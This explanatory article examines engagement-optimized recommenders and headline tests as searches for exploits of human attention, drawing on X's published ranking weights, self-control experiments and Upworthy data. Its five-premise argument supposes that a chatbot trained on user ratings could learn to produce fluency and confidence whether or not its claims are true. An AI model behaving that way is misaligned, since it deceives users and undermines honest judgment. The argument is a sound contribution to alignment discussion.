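# Engagement-optimized recommenders and content as searches for exploits of human attention

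## How ranking systems learn from behavior, and the argument drawn from them

A recommender system is software that picks and orders items for each user from a large stock, such as posts in a social media feed, videos on YouTube, films on Netflix or products on Amazon. Most large social platforms order their feeds mainly by predicted engagement, where engagement means recorded behavior such as clicks, watch time, comments, shares and return visits. Publishers, video makers and game studios use related methods to choose headlines, thumbnails and prices. These methods keep what people respond to and drop what they ignore, so some writers on technology and artificial intelligence treat them as a long search for whatever holds human attention, including things that hold it against a person's own better judgment. Building on this view, a further argument is that a stronger search aimed at human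 judgment would find stronger ways to mislead it.

### One trip around the loop

X, formerly Twitter, could show a user any of millions of posts at any moment, too many for a large model to examine closely while the user waits. Recommenders therefore work in stages. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (2022) describes a fast, deliberately overbroad filter that picks candidate items, a ranking model that scores each one, and a last step that rearranges the list to give the feed as a whole properties such as variety.

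The stages are easiest to see at X, which published much of its ranking code in August 2026, along with the settings in use. According to Kumari, in *X opens algorithm to public that determines how posts are ranked, filtered*, the company withheld the systems that predict whether a post breaks its rules. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a walk-through whose writer traced the code with the help of AI, follows a single request. When someone opens the feed, the software gathers a few thousand candidates. Some are recent posts from accounts the person follows. To find the rest, a model compares a numerical profile of the person, based partly on recent activity, with profiles of posts from other accounts. The ranking model then makes about sixty predictions for each post, such as how likely this person is to like it, reply to it, copy its link, mute its author or report it, and how many seconds they will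 spend looking at it. The software combines the predictions into one score, keeps 50 posts and displays 35, with the other 15 held to replace any that fail a final visibility check.

The platform logs how people respond to the feed, including which posts they like, reply to or ignore. Its engineers retrain the model on those logs, adjusting its parameters until its predictions fit what people did, and the adjusted model produces the next feed. A post that nobody saw leaves no record of how people would have responded to it. X compensates slightly by lifting one little-seen post from a small account toward the fifteenth or sixteenth place in the feed.

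In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms*, Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan gives the usual reason that companies optimize for engagement. A company may care about advertising revenue, or about users who are happy and come back, but it has no good way to connect either goal with the choice of one post for one person at one moment. Engagement, which he defines as any score that depends only on a user's moment-to-moment actions, gives feedback on every post in the feed. It is a proxy, a measurable signal that a system optimizes in place of what the designer or user wants. Narayanan adds that developers know engagement's limits and build in many other considerations.

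### From predictions to a score

The ranking model produces a list of probabilities, and a feed needs a single order. The usual way to get one is a weighted sum. The designers give each action a weight *w*, and the model supplies the probability *p* that this user will take that action on this post:

score = *w*(like) × *p*(like) + *w*(comment) × *p*(comment) + …

The post with the highest score goes first. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) describes the core of a ranking algorithm as typically a sum of this kind, though the full algorithm often has hundreds more terms. The paper drew on a workshop with staff from seven large platforms and academics.

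Two posts might compete for one place in a feed. Many people quietly like Post A. Fewer people like Post B, but more of them want to reply to it.

| | Chance of a like | Chance of a comment | Score with equal weights | Score if a comment is worth 15 likes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post A | 10% | 1% | 0.10 + 0.01 = 0.11 | 0.10 + 0.15 = 0.25 |
| Post B | 4% | 5% | 0.04 + 0.05 = 0.09 | 0.04 + 0.75 = 0.79 |

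With equal weights, A ranks above B. B moves ahead once a comment counts for more than 1.5 likes, and when a comment counts for 15, B scores about three times as high as A. A modest change to one setting can therefore reorder many feeds, even when the posts and readers stay the same.

Real weights have differed by much more than that. Facebook and YouTube have both changed what their systems reward over the years. In the formula Twitter published in 2023, a reply counted for 13.5 and a like for 0.5, according to Social Media Today. In the August 2026 release, a like still counts for 0.5, but a reply counts for 5 and a copied link for 20, according to *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (Antipov, 2026). With the 2026 weights for likes and replies, Post B would still beat Post A, by 0.27 to 0.10.

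X's list also gives negative weights to a tap on "not interested" (−43.2) and to a report (−234). Each weight multiplies the probability that one particular viewer will act, not the number of people who have already acted. Antipov recounts that X's developers added this correction the day after the release, because some readers of the code had divided 234 by 0.5 and concluded that one report cancels 468 likes. A report is on average more than a thousand times less likely than a like, so it needs a large weight to have a noticeable effect on the score. If a viewer has a 10% chance of liking a post and a 0.01% chance of reporting it, the first adds 0.05 to the score and the second subtracts about 0.023. The total is then adjusted further. For instance, posts from accounts that the viewer does not follow keep 75% of their score, and each extra post by the same author counts for less than the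 one before, down to a floor of 25%.

### Tests that choose the weights and the designs

Companies have no theory from which to calculate that a comment is worth, say, 15 likes. Cunningham and colleagues found no consensus on how to estimate the weights that would keep the most users over the long run, and they note that experiments can explore only a small part of the possible combinations. Companies can, however, run A/B tests, which assign users at random to two versions and compare their behavior. Random assignment should make the two groups otherwise alike, so a difference too large to be luck is evidence that the version caused it.

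Suppose 100,000 people see one thumbnail and 4.0% of them click, while another 100,000 see a second thumbnail and 4.2% click. The lift, the percentage change in a metric that the test attributes to the new version, is 5%. If the two thumbnails were equally good, a gap that wide would turn up about once in forty tests. With only 1,000 people in each group, the same gap could easily be due to chance. A platform with hundreds of millions of users can therefore detect and keep improvements far too small for any editor to notice, and accumulate them for years.

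The experiments that decide whether to launch a change typically last one or two weeks, according to Cunningham and colleagues, although teams may also keep a comparison group without the new features for six to twelve months. These tests favor changes that improve the measured outcomes while the test runs, and the longer-term effects can be different. Facebook once gave a random group of users a feed ranked with fewer of its quality terms, and the largest effect came from switching off the terms against clickbait and "ad farms". After a month those users were more active by most measures, with about 0.4% more posts seen, but after two years they were less active. From the first month alone, the quality terms would have appeared to reduce activity on Facebook.

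An ordinary A/B test also sends half of its audience to the worse version until it ends. A bandit algorithm reduces this waste by shifting traffic toward the better options while it is still testing them. The name comes from a gambler who faces a row of slot machines, or "one-armed bandits", and must divide the evening between finding the best machine and playing it. In one common design, the algorithm keeps a range of plausible click rates for each headline, which starts wide and narrows with more evidence. For every new reader, it draws one rate at random from each headline's range and shows the headline with the highest draw. A headline with 8 clicks from 100 readers will usually beat one with 4 from 100, so it gets most of the traffic, but the weaker headline is still shown occasionally in case the early numbers were a fluke. X's code contains an optional bandit of this kind for trying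 out posts from small accounts. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* reports that it is off by default.

### Weaknesses that nobody has named

A person who writes a manipulative advertisement usually has some theory of why it will work, but a ranking model doesn't need one. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?*, Narayanan examines Twitter's 2023 code and points out that it does not specify how to rank tweets. Models learn that from data on past engagement. He considers the data much more important than the code, and argues that two different algorithms trained on the same data will behave more alike than one algorithm trained on two different sets of data, because the data contains the patterns in people's behavior.

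Suppose people who are short of sleep tend to linger on posts about an unresolved quarrel. A ranking system can learn to use this tendency even if no engineer has thought of it and no database field is labeled "unresolved quarrel". The logs record that certain viewers, at certain hours, stayed longer on posts with certain numerical features. Retraining raises the predicted viewing time for similar posts and viewers, so the ranker moves those posts up. More people then linger on them, which adds examples to the next round of training. An A/B test shows that the new model increases time spent, so the company keeps it. The logs do not distinguish a person who stayed because the post was worth reading from one who could not look away, since both produce the same viewing time.

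Signals that people give without deciding to are especially open to this. In 2023 Narayanan credited Twitter for using a formula that did not appear to predict whether someone would pause over a tweet. He wrote in the same Knight First Amendment Institute piece that ranking on such acts promotes trashy content that people gape at but would never share. X's August 2026 weights do include pauses, adding 0.004 for each predicted second of viewing. By these weights alone, 125 predicted seconds count as much as a like predicted with certainty.

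X's reply predictor had an unintended side effect. Nikita Bier, the company's former head of product, wrote in a post quoted in 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* that it had been the largest contributor to ragebait (posts that provoke people into answering) in users' feeds. The system ranked posts partly by predicted replies, and anger reliably drew replies. This is an executive's account, not a measurement, but X did act on the problem. For original posts between people who follow each other, a predicted reply now has a weight of 20 instead of 5, which favors conversation between these users over quarrels with strangers.

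### From superstimuli to recommenders

The idea of a superstimulus, an exaggerated stimulus that triggers an evolved response more strongly than the natural one, comes from the study of animals. In the mid-twentieth century, the Dutch biologist Niko Tinbergen found that some nesting birds would choose an oversized dummy egg over their own. A preference for larger eggs serves a bird well as long as every egg it encounters is real, so there was no selection pressure for an upper limit.

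Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Superstimuli and the Collapse of Western Civilization* (2007) applied the idea to consumer markets, with the candy bar as its plainest example. A candy bar holds more concentrated sugar, salt and fat than any food in the environment where human taste evolved, so the sense that once guided people to nourishing food now leads them away from it. The market pressure to make the bar healthy is weaker than the pressure to make it tasty, because people cannot taste how healthy a food is.

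His main worry was video games. He wrote that at least three people had died after playing online for days without rest. He guessed that the techniques involved included rewards at irregular intervals, a score that only goes up, and challenges set at the edge of what a player can manage. His account of the commercial pressure behind these techniques mattered more for what came later. A company that makes its game 5% more addictive might take half of a competitor's customers (the figures are illustrative), and that incentive remains even when players start to suffer. He did not think people could simply refuse, because resisting takes effort even for those with plenty of willpower, and human willpower evolved against weaker temptations.

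Readers disputed this in the comments beneath the essay. One argued that people who find candy too tempting can avoid the places that sell it, and that in economists' models such self-control repeatedly turns out to be good enough unless people underestimate how weak they are. Another had never bought *World of Warcraft* because it looked too addictive, and reasoned that a game that was too addictive would lose customers for the same reason.

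In Yudkowsky's essay, product designers carry out the search, guided by sales figures. A recommender runs a similar search automatically, with a separate result for every user. This made it an attractive example for people who work on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people want. In an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, Vendrov and Nixon described recommendation as one of the most powerful optimization processes in the world, using thousands of engineers and a good part of global computing power to raise numbers that are only weakly correlated with what users care about. A better-aligned recommender would serve what people would want if they had more information and more time to think.

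Much of Vendrov and Nixon's case was practical. They saw recommenders as a testing ground for methods that more capable AI would need, because recommenders have billions of users, abundant human feedback and outsiders constantly trying to game them. They opened the essay by blaming recommenders for damage to relationships, reduced cognitive capacity and political radicalization. In a note of October 2021, they conceded that the evidence for such concrete harms is "quite weak and speculative", but added that their main argument does not strongly depend on it. The computer scientist Stuart Russell has made the bolder claim that recommenders modify their users.

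### The argument in five premises

The version of the argument set out below extends from feeds to more powerful systems and needs two definitions. An exploit of attention is a stimulus or design that holds a person's attention in a way they would reject on reflection. An exploit of judgment is an input that makes a person believe, approve or choose wrongly by their own standards, such as a flawed proof that a mathematician accepts as sound.

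1. Recommenders, A/B tests and their relatives search over content and design, and human response supplies the score.
2. These searches found things that hold people's attention against their considered interest.
3. Nobody knew of some of these things, or intended them, beforehand.
4. Stronger search found more potent ones.
5. Judgment resembles attention in the respects that matter.

Therefore stronger optimizers aimed at judgment would find more potent exploits of it.

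A ranker almost literally searches. Every optimizer chooses from a search space, which is a set of items, designs or schedules, and a ranker chooses by predicted response. An optimizer's strength is how good an option it finds, given its model, data, feedback and search space. A larger model, longer logs, quicker feedback or a bigger stock of videos can each make the search stronger. Showing that stronger search found more potent exploits therefore requires comparing searches that differ in one of these ways. It also requires evidence that the extra engagement came through means people would reject, because better recommendations also raise watch time.

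The claim that some exploits surprised everyone matters for regulation. If designers had understood every exploit before deploying it, the record would show old tricks on a larger scale, and a careful regulator could list in advance what to forbid. If the claim is true, a list of known tricks offers less protection against future searches.

The last premise extends the argument from feeds to beliefs. People often judge a claim by cues that usually accompany truth, such as fluency, confidence and the agreement of others, much as a gull judges an egg by its size. A system scored on human approval, such as a chatbot trained on users' ratings, could in principle learn to produce these cues whether or not its claims are true. The argument requires that human judgment have weaknesses of this kind and that the optimizer get feedback often enough to find them. Even if all five premises are granted,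 the conclusion is still an inference from human attention to human judgment, and it gives no estimate of how potent the new exploits would be.

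## What makes something an exploit of attention

Viewing time doesn't distinguish a good hour on a feed from an hour spent meaning to leave. Anyone who claims that optimizers have found things that hold attention against people's considered interest therefore needs another way to tell the two apart. Possible criteria are deception, regret, loss of self-control and rejection on reflection, but these lead to different answers even in ordinary cases.

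### Four cases

One person stays up until 3 a.m. to finish a gripping novel. Another clicks on a headline about an actor's arrest and finds an article about a scene in his next film. A third opens a bag of chips for a handful and eats the whole bag. A fourth opens a feed to answer one message and puts the phone away an hour later.

| | Deception | Regret | Loss of self-control | Rejection on reflection |
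|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gripping novel | No | Sometimes, over the lost sleep | Yes, if the reader meant to stop at midnight | Usually not |
| Misleading headline | Yes | Briefly | Rarely | Yes |
| Bag of chips | No | Often | Often | Depends on the eater |
| Feed opened for one message | Usually not | Often | Yes | Usually |

Deception means that a person attends to something because of a false belief about what they will get. Outsiders can check for it fairly easily, since they can compare a headline with its article without asking readers what they want. But every post in the commuter's feed may be accurate, and an endless scroll doesn't mislead anyone about what they will get. A definition based only on deception would therefore cover misleading headlines and thumbnails but exclude most of what critics dislike about feeds.

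Regret covers more, but it depends on hindsight. This criterion would count anything that leaves people wishing they had spent the time differently. That includes some good novels, since the novel's reader may regret the lost sleep the next day and still recommend the book. People also regret sensible choices that turn out badly, such as watching a well-reviewed film that bored them. The criterion would also miss the designs that people notice least, because someone who never notices where the evening went has nothing to regret.

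*Before You Scroll Again* (2026), a study of social media sessions that people regret, follows Inzlicht and colleagues in treating self-control as how a person resolves a conflict between an immediate, less important reward and a more valued but distant goal. It also cites a finding by Reinecke and Hofmann that more than half of social media sessions conflict with other important goals. Such a conflict isn't necessarily a failure of self-control, since a person who puts off the dishes to watch a video may have chosen well. Economists use a stricter definition, in which self-control fails when people consume more than they would have chosen in advance. By that definition, the chips and the feed count, as does the novel if its reader had planned to stop at midnight. The misleading headline usually doesn't, because a click that wastes ten seconds rarely breaks anyone's plan.

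The criterion in the definition of an exploit of attention, rejection on reflection, is closest to an idea of the philosopher Harry Frankfurt. He distinguished first-order desires, such as wanting to see the next video, from second-order desires, which are about what to want. *Recommended Selves* (Brown, 2026) uses this distinction to argue that recommenders frustrate people's second-order desires, because the behavior recommenders learn from is weak evidence of those desires. The commuter wants the next video but would rather not want it, while the novel's reader is glad to want the next chapter and will probably look for another book that is just as hard to put down. Both stayed longer than they had planned, and the criterion distinguishes them by whether they accept what kept them there.

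Its weakness is that a person may have no considered view until somebody asks for one. Brown cites psychologists' finding that people construct some preferences only when asked about them, and imagines a lawyer who discovers that she would rather be a painter after a colleague asks whether she always saw herself practicing law. A survey about screen time could likewise create the preferences it records. People may also disown a pleasure because their friends look down on it, in which case their answer reflects their friends' attitudes.

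*Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026) gives a more practical definition. It calls a feature addictive if users choosing in advance would prefer not to have it, even though they use it in the moment. A feature that is merely engaging makes people want to allow themselves more of it. Both kinds raise time spent, so both would pass an A/B test on time spent. The economists say more research on this distinction would help policymakers and courts, which suggests that little is known yet about particular features such as autoplay.

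### Two selves and one session log

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) gives a formal account of why viewing records cannot settle whether something exploits attention. It begins with a party guest who has emptied a bowl of potato chips. The host could reasonably conclude that the guest loves chips and refill the bowl, while the guest is hoping that somebody will take it away. If the guest had emptied a bowl of salad, refilling it would have been fine.

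In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, a user sees one item after another, and an impulsive self and a reflective self share control of the user's choices. With probability *p*, which they call the content's moreishness, an item appeals to the impulsive self and the user moves on to the next without considering whether to leave. Otherwise, the reflective self decides. After each item, there is a probability *q* that the reflective self still has something to gain from another. Once it has had enough, further items are worth nothing to it. Kleinberg and colleagues take the reflective self's preferences to be what the person actually wants.

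Suppose first that impulse alone keeps the user going. The user sees the first item for certain, the second with probability *p*, the third with probability *p*², and so on, which gives an expected run of

1 + *p* + *p*² + … = 1/(1 − *p*).

That is 2 items when *p* is 0.5 and 10 when *p* is 0.9. In the full model the reflective self wants 1/(1 − *q*) items on average, and the impulsive run starts from the last of these. Impulse therefore adds one item fewer than the run contains, or *p*/(1 − *p*), which comes to 1 extra item at 0.5 and 9 at 0.9. The expected session is

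session length = 1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*).

To value the session, let *v* be the average worth of an item that the reflective self wants, and let *W* be the worth of whatever the user would otherwise do in the time an item takes. Each wanted item gains the user *v* − *W*, and each extra one costs *W*:

net value = (*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *pW*/(1 − *p*).

Two feeds can then produce sessions of the same length for opposite reasons. In this illustration *v* is 6 and *W* is 1.

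| | *q* | *p* | Items wanted | Items added by impulse | Session length | Net value to the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feed A | 0.9 | 0.5 | 10 | 1 | 11 | 49 |
| Feed B | 0.5 | 0.9 | 2 | 9 | 11 | 1 |

Feed A's user wanted almost everything they saw. Feed B's user came for two items and stayed for nine more, and the visit was barely worth making. Even with a billion sessions from each feed, a company could not tell them apart by session length, because swapping the values of *p* and *q* leaves the distribution of lengths unchanged.

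Now suppose that Feed B's engineers test content that is increasingly moreish but otherwise the same. At *p* = 0.5, the average session is 3 items and its net value is 9. At 0.8, the session is 6 items and the value is 6, and at 0.9, the session is 11 items and the value is 1. Each test looks like a success because sessions get longer. Slightly above 0.9, the session reaches 12 items and the value falls to zero. Beyond that point, the reflective self, which decides whether to open the app, stays away. Kleinberg and colleagues use this to explain why some of the heaviest users suddenly quit "cold turkey". They also prove that, when only moreishness varies, the setting with the longest sessions leaves the user with no net benefit.

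Moreish content is not necessarily bad. In another of their examples, content that appeals more to impulse is also worth more per item to the reflective self, so the user's benefit can rise with engagement before it falls. Gripping novels are presumably in the range where benefit is still rising. Engagement can also serve a user badly without any impulse. A person who wants to fix a tap may sit through a long series of instructional videos when one short video would have been enough, and continuing is sensible at each step because the tap still leaks. This would not be an exploit by the criterion of loss of self-control, but it would be by the criterion of rejection on reflection if the videos were drawn out to keep people watching.

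The platform in the model tries only to make its users happy, but it fails because it assumes that their behavior shows what they want. If no available content were very moreish and all of it were about equally valuable, maximizing engagement would serve users nearly as well as possible. Whether real feeds meet these conditions is an empirical question that the model does not settle. The model also simplifies people considerably by assuming that they correctly judge whether a visit will be worthwhile and that one session has no effect on how much they want to use the platform the next day.

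There is some reason to expect rankers to drift toward content that people react to on impulse. Lerman (2026) argues in *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* that fast, emotional reactions are more frequent than reflective judgments and vary less from person to person, so a system trained to predict behavior will learn them best. This is a position paper, and it does not measure how far rankers drift.

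Users could in principle counter this by refusing to engage with tempting items. Shirali (2025), in *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, extends the model to examine how far ahead they would have to plan for this to work. For example, someone may want calm music while working but also be a fan of a singer whose songs are distracting. Skipping the singer means less enjoyment now but better recommendations later, which is worthwhile only for a listener who looks far enough ahead. A shortsighted listener ends up with whatever holds their attention longest. A small extra click to signal disinterest would considerably reduce how far ahead users need to plan. The same listener may want those songs in the evening, so whether a recommendation is an exploit can depend on the time of day as well as the person.

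### What people do when they can set limits

If session logs can't be used to tell whether people open an app because they value it or on impulse, an experimenter can give people a way to limit their own use and see whether they take it. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, who also wrote the 2026 brief, did this in *Digital Addiction* (2021). In 2020 they recruited about 2,000 American adults with Android phones and had them install an app that recorded their screen time. The study covered Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers.

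The researchers assigned two treatments at random and independently of each other. One paid people $2.50 for every hour they cut from their use over three weeks. The other let them set a daily time limit for each app, with changes taking effect the next day. When a person reached a limit, the app closed, and in most cases they could not override the limit immediately.

The payments cut use by 56 minutes a day, or 39%. After the payments stopped, the people who had received them still used the apps 19 minutes a day less than the others over the next three weeks, and 12 minutes a day less over the three weeks after that. This is evidence of habit formation, in which using something today increases the demand for it tomorrow.

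The limits are a more direct test of self-control, because participants weren't paid to set them. Use fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over twelve weeks, and 78% of the people offered limits set some that constrained their use and kept them through the final weeks. On average, participants would give up $4.20 for three more weeks of access to the feature, which they would have no reason to do if they simply enjoyed all the time they spent.

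The economists fitted a model to these results to estimate how much long-run use comes from self-control problems. The direct effect is about the 22 minutes that the limits removed. Habit amplifies this effect because each day's excess use increases the next day's demand. With both effects included, they estimate that people would use the six apps 48 minutes (31%) less per day if they had no self-control problems.

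The figure depends on assumptions about how demand responds to price and how quickly habits fade. The participants were volunteers recruited through Facebook and Instagram in the first months of the pandemic, although reweighting the sample to resemble the country raises the estimate. The surveys guided participants in setting limits that matched their stated ideal, and the economists expect that offering the feature alone would have had a smaller effect. In the 2026 brief, Allcott and colleagues add that platforms have changed since 2020, notably through the growth of short-form video.

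A larger gap in the evidence for exploits is that the experiment did not compare one ranking system with another, or a ranked feed with an unranked one, so it does not measure how many of the 48 minutes are due to an optimizer. The same participants named exercise, retirement savings and healthy eating among their main self-control problems, and such problems can arise without a recommender. The estimate also excludes anything that holds people's attention without a lapse of self-control.

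### Staying on an app one wishes did not exist

A person with full self-control may use an app every day because everyone else is on it. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues measured this in 2023 among more than 1,000 American college students, using real payments and a procedure designed to elicit honest valuations (*When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, 2024).

Researchers asked active users of TikTok or Instagram how much they would need to be paid to deactivate their account for four weeks while everyone else kept using theirs. They then repeated the question, telling users to assume that the researchers had asked all the other participating students at their university to deactivate for pay. Finally, they asked users how much they would value having all participating students deactivate, including themselves.

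| Average valuation for four weeks | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Quit alone | Would need $55 | Would need $47 |
| Quit when other participants have been asked to quit | Would need $39 | Would need $37 |
| Have all participants quit, including oneself | Would pay $24 | Would pay $6 |

Of the TikTok users, 60% would have paid to have the platform switched off for everyone, as would 46% of the Instagram users, even though the $55 taken alone suggests that people value the product highly. *Product market traps in social media* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2026) reports that students most often said they still used it for fear of missing out, but also mentioned entertainment, information and addiction.

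To test whether students were expressing a general dislike of technology companies or of other people's phone habits, the researchers ran the same experiment with navigation apps, which people can give up without feeling left out. Students wanted to keep those apps, even when asked about everyone giving them up. The sample is a more serious limitation. Only 57% of the people who began the TikTok survey and 46% of those who began the Instagram one agreed to take part in a deactivation study, and people willing to consider quitting may like the apps less than others do. Students also put the chance that the mass Instagram deactivation would happen at only about 45%, though those who thought it more likely were more negative about the app.

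A time limit would do little for a student in this position, because the student is not overusing the app by their own standards. Nobody has deceived them either. On reflection, they would reject how unpleasant it is to be absent, and companies can make absence more unpleasant by design. Bursztyn and colleagues give the example of the iPhone's green message bubbles, which make it obvious who doesn't own an iPhone. A feature that keeps people on an app in this way is an exploit by the criterion of rejection on reflection. However, most of the effect that the experiment measured may come from the presence of friends, which no search had to discover.

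### The case for taking use at face value

Economists usually infer what people want from what they choose, a principle called revealed preference. People return to these apps daily for years, even though they have plenty of other things to do, and on this principle the simplest explanation is that they like them. A tired parent may want an hour of undemanding videos, and if they say in a survey that they use their phone too much, they may only be giving the respectable answer.

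The experiments give this view some support. About 42% of the participants in the limits study did not want to change how much they used their phones. Most felt that their phone made their life better, and 19% felt that it made their life worse. A product can be well worth having even if people spend more time on it than they would like. Allcott and colleagues put the cost of self-control problems at roughly $20 billion a year across all American social media users, while estimates of the yearly benefit from a single platform run from $50 billion to over $300 billion.

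The limits experiment is less open than a survey to the objection that people only say they want to use their apps less, because its participants locked themselves out of their own apps for weeks. The benefit estimates measure what a person would lose by leaving while others stay, and the students' answers cast doubt on that measure. Bursztyn and colleagues conclude that a product can be popular without benefiting its users, even when those users are fully rational.

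Averages also hide how much people differ. In the limits study, the estimated excess was under 10 minutes a day for 22% of participants and over 100 minutes for 13%. The same design can therefore be an exploit for some users and harmless entertainment for others, and a company that tracks only the average will have difficulty noticing.

Much of the public argument is about whether to call any of this addiction. The word has mattered more since March 2026, when a Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google liable for the design of their platforms. Economists define addiction as habit formation combined with self-control problems, and many people in the 2020 experiment met that definition. Psychiatrists' main diagnostic manual, the DSM-5, recognizes gambling disorder as a behavioral addiction but does not list one for social media. Techdirt's *The Social Media Addiction Verdicts Are Built On A Scientific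 Premise* (2026), an opinion piece critical of the verdicts, quotes the clinical psychologist Jacqueline Nesi. She thinks the word may fit a small number of people who can't stop even though their use severely impairs their lives, but that it is wrong for the vast majority of users. She also argues that applying it to everyone weakens the case against the platforms by shifting attention from their design to diagnosing individuals.

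Nesi and the economists are mostly measuring different things. A clinician looks for serious impairment, while an economist can find a self-control problem in someone who would like to spend half an hour less online in the evening. *How do social media platforms trap users in networks* (Donaldson, 2026) describes research at the University of New South Wales that doesn't rely on addiction as an explanation. It holds that people stay because being off the network is worse than being on it. An exploit of attention requires neither a diagnosis nor a habit. The misleading headline is an exploit even if its reader clicks once and never visits the site again.

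## Headlines and thumbnails chosen by test

The simplest way to search for what attracts attention is to A/B test several versions of a headline or thumbnail and keep the one that draws the most clicks. Newspapers used sensational headlines to sell copies long before the web, but their editors had no good way of knowing how many copies a different headline would have sold, whereas a website can test both.

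*The Upworthy Research Archive* (Matias, Munger and colleagues, 2021) describes how Upworthy, an American media site that started in 2012, tested its articles this way. Staff looked for online material they thought could become more popular with better promotion, and wrote several "packages" for it, each with a headline, an image and sometimes a short description. The site's software showed each visitor one package at random and recorded whether the visitor clicked. Editors followed the counts on a dashboard, ended the test when they felt they had seen enough, and usually published the winner. If no package did well, they could write new ones and test again. By the end of 2013, people were sharing Upworthy's articles on Facebook more often than those of all mainstream American media combined.

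### Why people click on what a headline leaves out

Upworthy became known for clickbait, a style of headline that wins clicks largely by withholding what the reader wants to know. In *When curiosity gaps backfire*, Aubin Le Quéré and Matias (2025) give the early example of a video first titled "Zach Wahls Speaks About Family". The site's founders changed the title to "Two Lesbians Had a Baby and This is What They Got", and the video drew 17 million views. The new title omits the speaker's name and the fact that the video is a speech, but it raises the question of what the two women got.

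The usual explanation comes from the economist and psychologist George Loewenstein, who argued in *The psychology of curiosity* (1994) that curiosity is a feeling of deprivation that arises when people notice a gap in their knowledge. Most of what people don't know never bothers them, because the question has not occurred to them. Golman and Loewenstein (2014), in *Curiosity, Information Gaps, and the Utility of Knowledge*, define an information gap as a question that a person is aware of but cannot answer. Someone who had never heard of Zach Wahls had no such question about him until the new caption raised one, and the quickest way to answer it was to click.

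A small amount of information tends to make people more curious. In *The Wick in the Candle of Learning*, Kang, Hsu and colleagues compare it to a "priming dose" that increases hunger. They had 19 students at the California Institute of Technology read 40 trivia questions, guess each answer, and rate their confidence and curiosity. Curiosity peaked when students thought they had about an even chance of being right, and was lower when they had no idea or were nearly certain. In another experiment, students could use scarce tokens or wait to learn an answer, and they were more willing to do so for the questions that made them most curious. A headline writer can apply this by revealing enough to raise a question while holding back the answer.

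Loewenstein's theory was also meant to explain why curiosity is intense, short-lived and linked to impulsive behavior, and why satisfying it tends to disappoint. These traits make it easy for a click test to favor an exploit of attention, because readers click before they know whether the answer is worth having, and the test records only the click. But many clicks made out of curiosity serve the reader well. When Kang and colleagues retested students one to two weeks later, the students were better at recalling the answers to questions they had first guessed wrong if they had been curious about them. A headline with a gap becomes an exploit when the article doesn't contain what the headline led readers to expect, or when readers would not have thought the answer worth their time.

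Withholding information from a headline does not always increase clicks. Aubin Le Quéré and Matias list nine earlier results from laboratory and field experiments on curiosity headlines. Two showed a clear benefit, three showed a clear loss, and four showed no clear effect in one direction. The researchers suspected that the earlier experiments had treated vagueness as a yes-or-no property when its effect depended on the amount.

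One study scored how concrete the headlines were in 8,977 of Upworthy's tests. Its software averaged published concreteness ratings of the words, on a scale where "tomato" scores 5 and "idea" scores 1.62, and gave the names of people, places and organizations the maximum. Where all the headlines in a test were very vague, the study's model predicted a click rate of 0.91% for a more concrete headline and 0.86% for a less concrete one. Where they were all very concrete, it predicted 1.17% for the vaguer headline and 1.06% for the more concrete one. Headlines were too vague in about 9% of the tests and too concrete in 51%, so writers more often gave away too much than too little, even at a site famous for withholding information. Upworthy's readers may have had an unusual taste for vague headlines, so the best level of concreteness could be different elsewhere.

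### What the Upworthy tests found

The archive covers January 2013 to April 2015 and contains 32,487 tests of 150,817 packages. Upworthy showed these packages about 538 million times, and they drew about 8.2 million clicks. Because the software assigned packages at random, researchers can use the archive to find out which kinds of wording cause people to click, though Upworthy did not design its tests for that purpose.

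Robertson, Pröllochs and colleagues (2023), in *Negativity drives online news consumption*, used 22,743 of these tests. They included about 105,000 headline variations, which received 5.7 million clicks from more than 370 million impressions (single showings to one viewer). After they removed tests that had not varied the headline, 12,448 tests and 53,699 headlines remained. The average headline had a click rate of 1.39%.

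For a headline of average length, about 15 words, each additional negative word increased the click rate by 2.3%, and each positive word reduced it by 1.0%. These are relative changes, so one negative word raises a click rate of 1.39% to about 1.42%, or roughly three more clicks for every 10,000 impressions. A site with hundreds of millions of impressions would gain many clicks, but the effect on any one reader is tiny. A single test would need about two million viewers per headline to have a good chance of detecting a difference this small. Upworthy's packages averaged about 3,600 impressions each, so the pattern is visible only when thousands of tests are pooled.

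The pattern is also fairly secure. According to LMU's *A new take on an old adage*, two research groups found it independently in the same data and submitted papers to the same journal in the same week, then combined their work. The result held when the researchers used other word lists and when they controlled for headline length and complexity.

Matias (2024) reports that 22% of the tests in the archive, all from between June 2013 and January 2014, may not have been properly randomized. The likely cause was a cache, a system that stores copies of web pages to cope with heavy traffic. It probably served one package to everyone until the stored copy expired, then switched to another, so packages reached people at different times of day. The archive's creators alerted seven teams that had used the data in published research on cause and effect. Each team repeated its analysis without the suspect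 tests, and none of their findings changed materially.

Most other effects of wording are also small, and several were unexpected. Robertson and colleagues predicted that words expressing anger, fear and sadness would all increase clicks. Sad words increased them slightly, fearful words reduced them, and angry words had no clear effect. The researchers suggest that anger and fear may matter more when people decide what to share, because sharing, unlike clicking, is public. In *Linguistic effects on news headline success*, Gligorić, Lifchits and colleagues (2023) found that "I", "she", "they" and related pronouns increased clicks, while "we" reduced them.

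Professional judgment was an unreliable guide to such effects. In *The Language That Drives Engagement*, Banerjee and Urminsky (2025) tested a wide range of wording cues from earlier research and industry advice on thousands of Upworthy's experiments. The cues affected clicks overall, but the research and advice often failed to predict whether a cue would increase or reduce them. A summary of the study *Reading dies in complexity* in State of Digital Publishing reports that readers preferred simple headlines in tests at Upworthy and *The Washington Post*, but journalists did not.

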